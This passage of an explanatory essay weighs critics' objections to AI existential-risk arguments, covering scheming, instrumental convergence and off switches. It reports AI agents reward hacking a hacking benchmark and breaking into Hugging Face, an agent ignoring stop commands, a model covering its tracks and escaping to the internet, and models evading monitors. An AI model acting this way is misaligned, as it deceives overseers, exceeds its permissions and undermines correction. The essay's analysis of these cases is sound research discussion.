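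Pinker replied at far greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opened with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He then said that Alexander and his co-authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, that it was about six weeks away, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The 2027 date was for the arrival of AGI, three years before the killing in the passage, but a reader could easily conclude that they had expected extinction in 2027.

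Pinker's argument about the odds was stronger. He noted that Alexander had once put the chance of extinction at one in five and another time at one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". An estimate that varies that much isn't a measurement, though even one in five would be alarming if it were close to right.

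Robbins, in a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, sensibly observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want regulation without a ban. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of Pinker's September letter, supports this. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They disagree about the pace of development and about extinction, a smaller gap than talk of dueling suggests.

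### Does intelligence come in quantities?

The first of Pinker's four arguments is about the word "intelligence". As Alexander quotes it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything.
2. Any real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.
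3. It can also know only what observation and experiment have revealed.
4. So nobody can simply extend the line from today's AI to a machine that surpasses people at everything.

Industry leaders do talk the way Pinker describes. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams reported. It is unclear what 1,000 times smarter would mean, or how it would differ from 500 times smarter.

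Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* develops the point with two examples. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then projected the trend forward. Both claims need a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, as on a ruler. School grades put children in order, but the step from first grade to second isn't the same amount of anything as the step from eleventh to twelfth.

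Alexander replies that he doesn't need anything so precise. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. He cites a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, for example, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person by any reasonable measure.

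He also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets, often without special training.

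Newer models usually have more computing power and data behind them, so nearly all their benchmark scores rise together, much as a child's height and vocabulary both increase with age. The correlation shows that the same process has improved many skills at once, but not that it will improve skills no benchmark measures, such as running a laboratory for ten years.

Alexander has the stronger argument about the premise itself, that AI will surpass people at nearly every task, because comparing the two task by task requires no unit of intelligence. He accepts that today's AI is "spiky", much better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects continued progress to lift even its weakest skills above ours. Pinker's objection is stronger against forecasts of when this will happen, because extending a line on a graph only makes sense if the vertical axis measures something.

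### Will current methods stall?

Another group of critics expects today's methods to stop improving before they reach human ability. Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable at abstract reasoning because they learn statistical patterns and lack explicit rules and symbols. He thought progress would require combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

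Yann LeCun makes a mathematical argument that a language model is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer is. The model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Suppose each token has a small, independent chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course about 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does.

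The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't hold. Errors need not be permanent, because a model can go back and correct a mistake, and a program that checks each step can reject a bad one. By autumn 2026, AI was succeeding at tasks that LeCun's argument implied were hopeless. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reported in September that AI had solved a mathematical problem that had defeated the best human mathematicians for almost a century. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Common Dreams reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude.

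These results badly weaken the claim that AI can't carry out long chains of reasoning. Marcus has a partial defense, because modern systems can write and run programs and use proof checkers, which makes them look more like the hybrids he recommended. He may have been right about the method, but the first premise is only that AI will surpass people by some method, so a successful hybrid would also support it. The members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI could likewise be right without contradicting the premise.

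### The record of predictions

The critics' earlier forecasts are another reason to be cautious about claims that AI has reached its limit. In 2022, Pinker, Marcus, Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued at length about whether larger language models would keep getting smarter. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders.

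Language models have made striking mistakes. GPT-3 could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 did stop. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but language models were soon answering that question too. In 2023, Pinker pointed to models that couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon.

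Alexander uses this record to argue that nobody has a good reason to put the limit of AI's progress "right here" or just below human level. He slightly overstates Pinker's part in the record. One 2023 remark he quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", is compatible with a lot of improvement. Pinker has also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become, and he said he hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them.

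What AI can't do yet has been a poor guide to what it will never do, but that doesn't make forecasts of rapid progress reliable. A former OpenAI engineer discussed by Cal Newport gave a deadline for runaway self-improvement, and it passed without that happening. AI could also pass many supposed limits and still reach a real one, and Alexander himself expects progress to level off eventually.

### Self-improvement and diminishing returns

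Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that AI will speed up its own development. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to doubt that this would lead to explosive growth. One is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

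Whether that would stop an explosion depends on whether the research needed for each doubling of an AI's ability grows faster than the speed of its research. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and an AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven, so progress keeps speeding up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, progress slows down, with the second taking 18 months and the third 27.

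By this test, Thorstad's example is less discouraging than it sounds. Chip density has doubled roughly every two years, about 20 times over the period, so an 18-fold increase in research means each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. If doubling chip density also doubled the researchers' abilities, progress would accelerate.

Intelligence almost certainly doesn't grow in proportion to computing power, and Thorstad's case is stronger on this point. He notes that in areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used implies the same thing, since each equal step in intelligence would cost several times as much as the one before. Altman answers that the economic value of each step grows faster still. That may explain why investors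 keep paying, but it doesn't make the next step any easier.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. Suppose AI did 90 percent of AI research instantly, while the other 10 percent, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, took as long as before. Research would go only ten times faster, however clever the AI became. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which is enough to worry anyone who thinks safety work needs time.

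The events of 2026 undermine the older objection that AI can't contribute to AI research. Dario Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up that research, and Wang expects that forthcoming models could automate it. But AI's rising share of the research shows only that more work is getting done, not whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, so Thorstad's objection to an explosion still stands. His objection is less useful against the first premise, because AI could surpass people through ordinary progress, without an explosion.

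### Knowledge that thinking can't supply

Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies mostly to the second premise, that ability brings power. Even a brilliant mind can't work out by reasoning alone whether a new drug damages the liver. Somebody has to give it to patients and wait. If most useful knowledge has to be gained this way, a superintelligence could learn only as fast as experiments and observations allowed, and people would have time to notice what it was doing.

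The impressive mathematical proofs don't count against this objection, because thinking alone achieves more in mathematics than in any other subject, and a computer can check a proof without running an experiment. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still need years to find out whether a drug works.

The best reply is that an AI could do damage with existing knowledge. The Korea Times reassures readers that AI-enabled hacking has so far used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication. But this also means that an AI needs no new science to break into a computer, and the same is true of much other harm. An AI could also run many experiments at once and choose them better than people do. Some would still take time, but an attacker needs only one plan that works and doesn't have to show that it is safe, as a drug company does with its product.

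Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, discusses the related idea that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. In weather, for example, differences too small for any instrument to detect grow until they determine next month's storms, so a mind far better than ours would still fail to forecast them. Wars and elections may be partly like this. Hacking is less so, because flaws in a program can be found, and a more capable searcher will find more of them.

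Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would also lack the physical means to survive without us. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI can't currently do any of these by itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centers. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each step toward that automated economy. Until then, they write, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, as we have reason to preserve plants that produce oxygen.

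This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could follow within months of a breakthrough. It is less comforting over a longer period. In *AI 2027* the AI waits, behaves well, and kills people only after it has covered the prairies with factories and solar panels. Companies also have every commercial reason to automate mines and factories, so people may build most of that economy themselves. A checkpoint protects nobody unless somebody recognizes it and is willing to stop there. (Whether an AI would want to deceive or replace anyone is a separate question, about its goals.)

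Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that persuades people to do its physical work. They recommend teaching the public to recognize manipulation, as companies train staff to spot phishing emails. Such teaching would help, but phishing still fools some people after years of training, and an attacker may need only a few. Humans could also permanently lose control of AI even if it still depended on human workers.

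### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI's influence will spread slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers improve the methods, developers turn them into products, people and organizations start to use the products, and institutions reorganize around them. A breakthrough in methods doesn't automatically advance the later stages.

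Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because their buildings were still laid out for steam. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

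Critics also question the usual comparison between a superintelligence and an unaided human. People have always used tools to become more powerful, and they will have AI tools too. So critics argue that the comparison should be between an AI acting alone and people equipped with other AI systems. This narrows the gap, provided that those systems are nearly as capable as the lone AI and keep helping people.

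AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026 don't refute the argument that adoption will be slow. Proving a major theorem doesn't make hospitals buy software faster, and regulators still have to read the trial results. Recent progress has probably weakened this argument less than the other objections to the first two premises.

The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly offers more reassurance about jobs and the economy than about catastrophe. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's models when they broke into it, and being slow to adopt technology would not have kept them out. AI companies are institutions too, and they can use a new model for their own research long before a hospital approves it. Even if most of the world takes decades to reorganize around AI, the companies that are quickest to use the most capable systems will have them throughout that time.

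## How do critics answer the claim that such AI would escape human control?

An AI that surpassed people at everything would still be harmless if it pursued the goals its developers intended, or if people could always stop it. The last two premises of the argument for existential risk are that we can't count on either. Critics reply that AI has no reason to resist us, that people can switch it off, that a central argument for hidden goals rests on a mistake about probability, and that nobody can explain how the disaster would happen.

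### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in the Scientific American article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They said intelligence doesn't produce such a drive "any more than horns do". On this view, an AI would seek power only if somebody built the desire in.

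Stuart Russell objected in a public Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a toy version of his coffee robot, which earns a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person first.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the person's chance of switching off the robot is *p*. A robot that ignores the person can expect 1 − *p* points, while one that presses the button gets the full point. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, however small. Russell wanted to show only that the robot needs no fear, hatred or survival instinct to reach this result.

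LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he thought only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine such a goal with no safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. In the toy example, the designers could subtract *c* points for harming a person. The robot would then press the button only if *p* were larger than *c*, so a big enough penalty would solve the problem.

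It solves the problem of that button, but a robot that loses points for pressing it might lock the door instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats for anyone to write down. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he pointed out that an all-powerful robot wouldn't have to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too.

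They then argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which he saw as an ordinary correction of an objective with bad side effects. Russell saw the case as proof that clever engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but the company could correct its software because the software did nothing to prevent it. The example therefore doesn't show whether people could correct a machine that resisted correction.

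By the end, LeCun listed several points on which he thought they agreed, including that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He still thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a powerful machine whose objective they couldn't change. Yoshua Bengio, who was trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving alignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If Bengio was right, they disagreed partly about how much risk is tolerable, which technical facts can't settle.

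Russell's example shows that an ordinary goal can give a machine a reason to protect itself, but not that real AI systems will behave this way. Other researchers have tried to prove more general results about power-seeking. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

### Do language models want anything?

LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said engineers trained a system to meet an objective, and the system then carried out its task without regard to that objective. Mesazhi reported doubts about deadly goals from Colin Fraser of Meta. Fraser was referring to language models, which developers build quite differently from an imaginary coffee robot.

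Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, explains why the difference might matter, citing an AI practitioner who writes as "Sam at apperceptive". In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and gradually comes to favor the ones that score well, so in a loose sense it wants a high score. But this takes a huge amount of trial and error, and Sam argues that it works only in confined worlds such as Go or simple video games. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, which gives it nothing comparable to want. In an article on the Hugging Face intrusion, Cal Newport says it is nonsensical to think a language model might develop malicious intent, given its "static architecture" (Newport).

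Scott Alexander accepts part of this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Early language models did seem to avoid the problem, because a model that imitates a nice person will mostly be nice. But companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added reinforcement learning on coding, hacking and games. Because that training rewards success, Alexander expects it to instill goals based on it, including a general tendency to acquire useful abilities.

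Newport's point about architecture does little to rebut the claim. A chess program's settings don't change during a game either, and it still plays to win. Fraser is right that nothing makes deadly goals inevitable, but an AI that works for hours to complete a task and finds ways around obstacles has goals in the only sense Russell's argument requires.

### Pulling the plug

A machine with a reason to protect itself might still fail to do so. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that cutting off its power, cooling or network would stop it in most scenarios. That is a good reason to think a misbehaving AI in 2026 would not cause human extinction.

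An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between May and late July. Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI seems to have discovered only several days later that its own AI was involved. The agents didn't have to overpower anyone to keep running. Olson adds that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

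Telling an AI to stop is also less reliable than cutting its power. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Summer Yue, whose job as a safety director at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, had watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk while it ignored her repeated commands to stop. The agent may not have been protecting itself, since software can ignore a command for more ordinary reasons, but her commands still failed.

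Nate Soares is more worried about a later stage. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he imagines robots that can build power plants, factories and more robots. At some point, he says, people "silently cross the point of no return", after which turning off the AI is no longer up to them. Such robots are a long way off, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling one, according to the same article. But people could lose the ability to turn off an AI sooner than that. They would have to find every copy if it copied itself onto computers around the world, and they would hesitate to turn it off if hospitals and banks depended on it.

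Live Science also argues, much as Richards and colleagues do, that an AI would spare the people it depends on. This assumes the AI would protect whatever it needs to keep running, which is instrumental convergence again. A critic who uses that assumption to reassure people can't also say that AI has no reason to preserve itself.

Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly, including if they lose control of them. This is a sensible response to the objection because it treats the off switch as something companies have to build and maintain.

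### Counting possible goals

Some researchers fear a kind of AI that would give nobody a reason to reach for the switch. They call it a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well during training because it wants to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the reasons to expect schemers in a long report, and one of them is known as the counting argument:

1. Training rewards good behavior, whatever the motive behind it.
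2. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well until it escapes supervision.
3. An AI that behaves well sincerely needs one of a fairly small set of goals.
4. So there are many more possible schemers than sincere systems, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning implies something known to be false, that neural networks are almost certain to "overfit" (memorize their training examples and fail on new ones). Counting implies this because there are vastly more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right.

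They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and the network was trained on 992 of them. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 possible answers to each of the other 99,999,008. The share of such functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

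Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are also possible by deliberately training some that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Some were very close to the network that normal training found, which got 98.5 percent of new examples right. So normal training doesn't choose at random among all the networks that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make dice fair. It gives absurd results elsewhere, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "it will rain frogs tomorrow" and "it won't," the rule gives a 50 percent chance of frogs. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate internal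 "goal" that training could set to anything. In their view, a goal is just a convenient way to describe a system's behavior, so a system that learns to behave well has good goals.

Carlsmith told them that he found a looser version more compelling, in which there are "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer, though he had already conceded that this version was "not especially principled". The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, also rejected the prominent counting arguments and worried that activists in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound reasoning (TurnTrout).

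Evan Hubinger, one of the first researchers to describe this danger, defended a corrected version of the argument in the comments on the essay. He argued that one should count the settings of a network's internal numbers, not the functions it could compute. Suppose a network has 100 on-off switches, and a rule for addition needs 20 of them set correctly. The other 80 can be in any position, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce the rule. If memorizing the examples takes 60 switches, only 2⁴⁰ settings do that. About a trillion times as many settings produce the rule as the memorized list, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

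The correction makes counting a valid method again, but it doesn't show that schemers would outnumber the alternatives. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, argued that they might. Overfitting shows up as soon as a network is tested on new examples. A capable schemer would get those right too, because doing so serves almost any goal it might have, so good performance can't rule out bad goals. Byrnes also accepted that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its lies, and that this makes scheming somewhat less likely. Nobody has been able to do the count for a real network.

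His comment persuaded at least one reader. A LessWrong reviewer had given the essay a "very grudging" +9 for its point about overfitting, but cut the score to +1 after reading the comment.

Belrose and Pope are right to reject the simple counting argument, but they go too far when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Even with that argument refuted, the probability of scheming depends on the remaining evidence. They do offer further reasons, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices a chance to escape. Those reasons are suggestive, but they can't support a figure that low.

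### Does good behavior carry over?

Experiments are better evidence than counting arguments, and their results partly support both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI seemed to have learned to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the AI had only learned to go right. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem.

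So training can instill the wrong goal without anyone noticing, and a small change can correct it once it is found. A pessimist would add that a scheming AI would try to hide the goal.

Anthropic has studied Claude, which is closer to the systems people worry about. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved, but scores on separate audits didn't. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

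These findings fit neither the gloomy prediction that training instills more or less random goals nor LeCun's expectation that AI would be much easier to control than people because engineers can directly modify its objective. Developers can train a model toward good behavior, but they can't yet tell how broadly that behavior will generalize.

### "Prophecies"

Many skeptics don't address an AI's goals because they first want to know how it would kill people. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes both him and Jacob Coxon, who admitted that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very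 difficult to convey specific scenarios," Coxon wrote.

Others have made the same complaint without the insult about childishness. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, says that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are better understood as "prophecies", because they all involve critical assumptions that nobody can test (Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026)). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments.

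Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that nobody could rule these threats out, but that all three would require human action and that whoever attempted them would face major obstacles. Nuclear command systems, for example, have strict safeguards, though the team added that this could change if governments brought AI into decisions about using the weapons.

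Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued that a synthetic plague would be hard to make. A virus requires the right ingredients in the right order under the right conditions, he said, and most attempts would fail. He also said that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare.

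Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which have no connection to the public internet. She noted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, had to get in on a USB drive. Her example is less reassuring than she intended, because someone did bring the worm in. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent AI could also act through a person, by tricking them into building and releasing a virus for it.

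Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a superintelligence would come up with methods people can't imagine. Others who share his view often explain this with chess. If you play a grandmaster, you can be almost certain you will lose, but you can't predict which moves will beat you, because that would take a grandmaster's skill.

The chess reply shows that a danger can be real even if nobody can say how it would unfold, but it assumes a lot. You expect to lose because the grandmaster has beaten hundreds of players like you, wants to win, and starts with as many pieces as you do. Nobody has a record of games against superintelligences, and whether an AI would want to win is a separate question, covered by the third premise. Even the best player in the world can't checkmate anybody with a lone king, and an AI would start with no body, no factories and no legal right to own anything.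 Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", which is fair when they replace an argument for the earlier premises, but less fair when somebody has already made that argument.

How much detail people can reasonably demand depends on the claim. Someone who says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 should explain how that could happen in the time available. Much less detail is needed to argue only that it would be reckless to build a machine much more capable than ourselves without knowing how to control it. Lawmakers need the most detail, as Xing argues, because a rule about DNA suppliers does not make nuclear command systems any safer.

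People who do give details often regret it. A long scenario is unlikely to be right in every detail, and critics can attack whichever step looks weakest. Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, probably the most detailed scenario available, and Steven Pinker used it as an example of a prediction going wrong. Critics should decide whether they want an illustration or a forecast before they ask for a scenario.

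### Rogue AI or careless company?

Each side interpreted the Hugging Face intrusion as support for what it already believed. The intrusion could have narrowed the disagreement, since it gave them a real event to discuss instead of a thought experiment.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation made up of 869 hacking challenges. Newport sees nothing rogue in what they did. ExploitGym had already shown that AI agents often succeeded through a different weakness from the one suggested to them, so it was not new for agents to take an unexpected route. He blames OpenAI's sloppiness, and cites a Financial Times report that the company had been warned of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that some of its staff were unsurprised when one occurred.

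Several specialists agree with him about who is to blame. Khlaaf said in an interview with the AI Now Institute that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products sound unstoppable. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more than 40 years, also blames the people who failed to set up a safe test. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard is surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't been monitoring whole sequences of actions, a practice he thinks should be standard.

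Critics have good reasons to see the incident as a security failure. Security engineers assume that anything they test may try to get out, so they hold the tester responsible if it does. The remedies are also familiar, such as cutting the test environment off from all outside networks. Some accounts of the incident were overdramatic. Olson criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compared one of the agents to Alexander the Great and described shutting agents down as a form of death. She prefers the explanation from OpenAI, which attributed the incident to extreme persistence, unauthorized communication, and "reward hacking", meaning that the agents found an unintended way to get a high score.

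But reward hacking is what the third premise predicts, so Olson's explanation makes the incident less dramatic but no less relevant to the argument. Olle Häggström makes this point in reply to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who said that the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own (Häggström, in *Going rogue*). In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns the whole earth into paperclip factories, and it doesn't develop an agenda of its own either. Häggström argues that if that AI "didn't go rogue", the phrase shouldn't reassure anyone.

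Much of the dispute is therefore about what "rogue" means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the agent hadn't gone rogue because it did what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says it had, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither thinks it had malicious goals. A company can be careless and its AI misaligned at the same time.

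Another incident is harder to describe as a system simply doing its job. Alexander reports that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation suggested that Mythos was working out how to cover its tracks. This is some evidence that a model can knowingly break a rule and hide it, but not that it has a long-term plan. Alexander also mentions a test in which Mythos hacked its way onto the internet and then posted details of how it had done so on public websites, which would be odd behavior for a model that was scheming.

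### What would count against each side

If these incidents are ordinary security failures, as critics argue, they should become rarer once developers isolate their tests properly and watch what their agents do, even as the models improve. If the problem is misalignment, as existential-risk researchers argue, better models should keep finding new ways to escape.

An escape from a well-isolated and closely monitored system would therefore be strong evidence against the critics. So would an AI that disobeyed clear instructions by resisting shutdown, or one that copied itself elsewhere and kept trying to avoid capture. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, a definition the Hugging Face agents didn't meet. Critics who say that language models have no goals should say what behavior would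 convince them otherwise. Häggström corresponded with people, including an academic computer scientist, who still thought the intrusion might have been a publicity stunt, and it is hard to imagine what could change their minds.

Existential-risk researchers would have to reconsider their position if models became much more capable while unintended behavior almost disappeared, including in situations unlike their training. But a model may behave well only because it can tell that someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more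 often than earlier models did. The models were following instructions, so these results show a growing ability to evade oversight, not an inclination to do so. The results still make good behavior in a test less reassuring than it used to be.

If bad behavior confirms the warnings and good behavior might be a pretense, then no behavior could count against them, and Khlaaf's complaint would be justified. One solution is to hide a goal in a model on purpose and see whether other researchers can find it by examining the model's internal workings. If their methods reliably found planted goals but found no hidden goals in ordinary models, that would be evidence against scheming, even if the models were good at recognizing tests.

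## Does learning the arguments change skeptics' minds?

People who warn about AI often suspect that skeptics don't know the argument well. Roman Yampolskiy's six types of skeptic include people who haven't read the literature and people who know only weak versions of the case. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, informed skeptics would be rare, and a good explanation would persuade many uninformed ones. Researchers have examined both predictions, mostly in small studies.

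### What the skeptics know

Severin Field examined the first prediction in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. The 111 respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to five of them:

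| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

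The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals tended to think the risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, drives for self-preservation and control emerge on their own in advanced AI, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters group beliefs, not necessarily people. Answers to the statement about tools averaged close to 3 with a modest spread, so many respondents probably took neither side.

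The three groups were fairly close on whether self-preservation drives would emerge. They differed far more on whether AI could be switched off and whether its risks are overstated, so they seem to disagree more about whether people can cope with AI than about what it will do.

The safety researchers' averages rest on very few people, apparently seven. Seven answers that add up to 11, for example, average 1.57. Industry's averages fit 14 people, although its reported 16.3 percent share of the 111-person sample would be 18. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people who join such a program usually worry about AI already.

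Many respondents knew little about the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37 percent must have heard of it.

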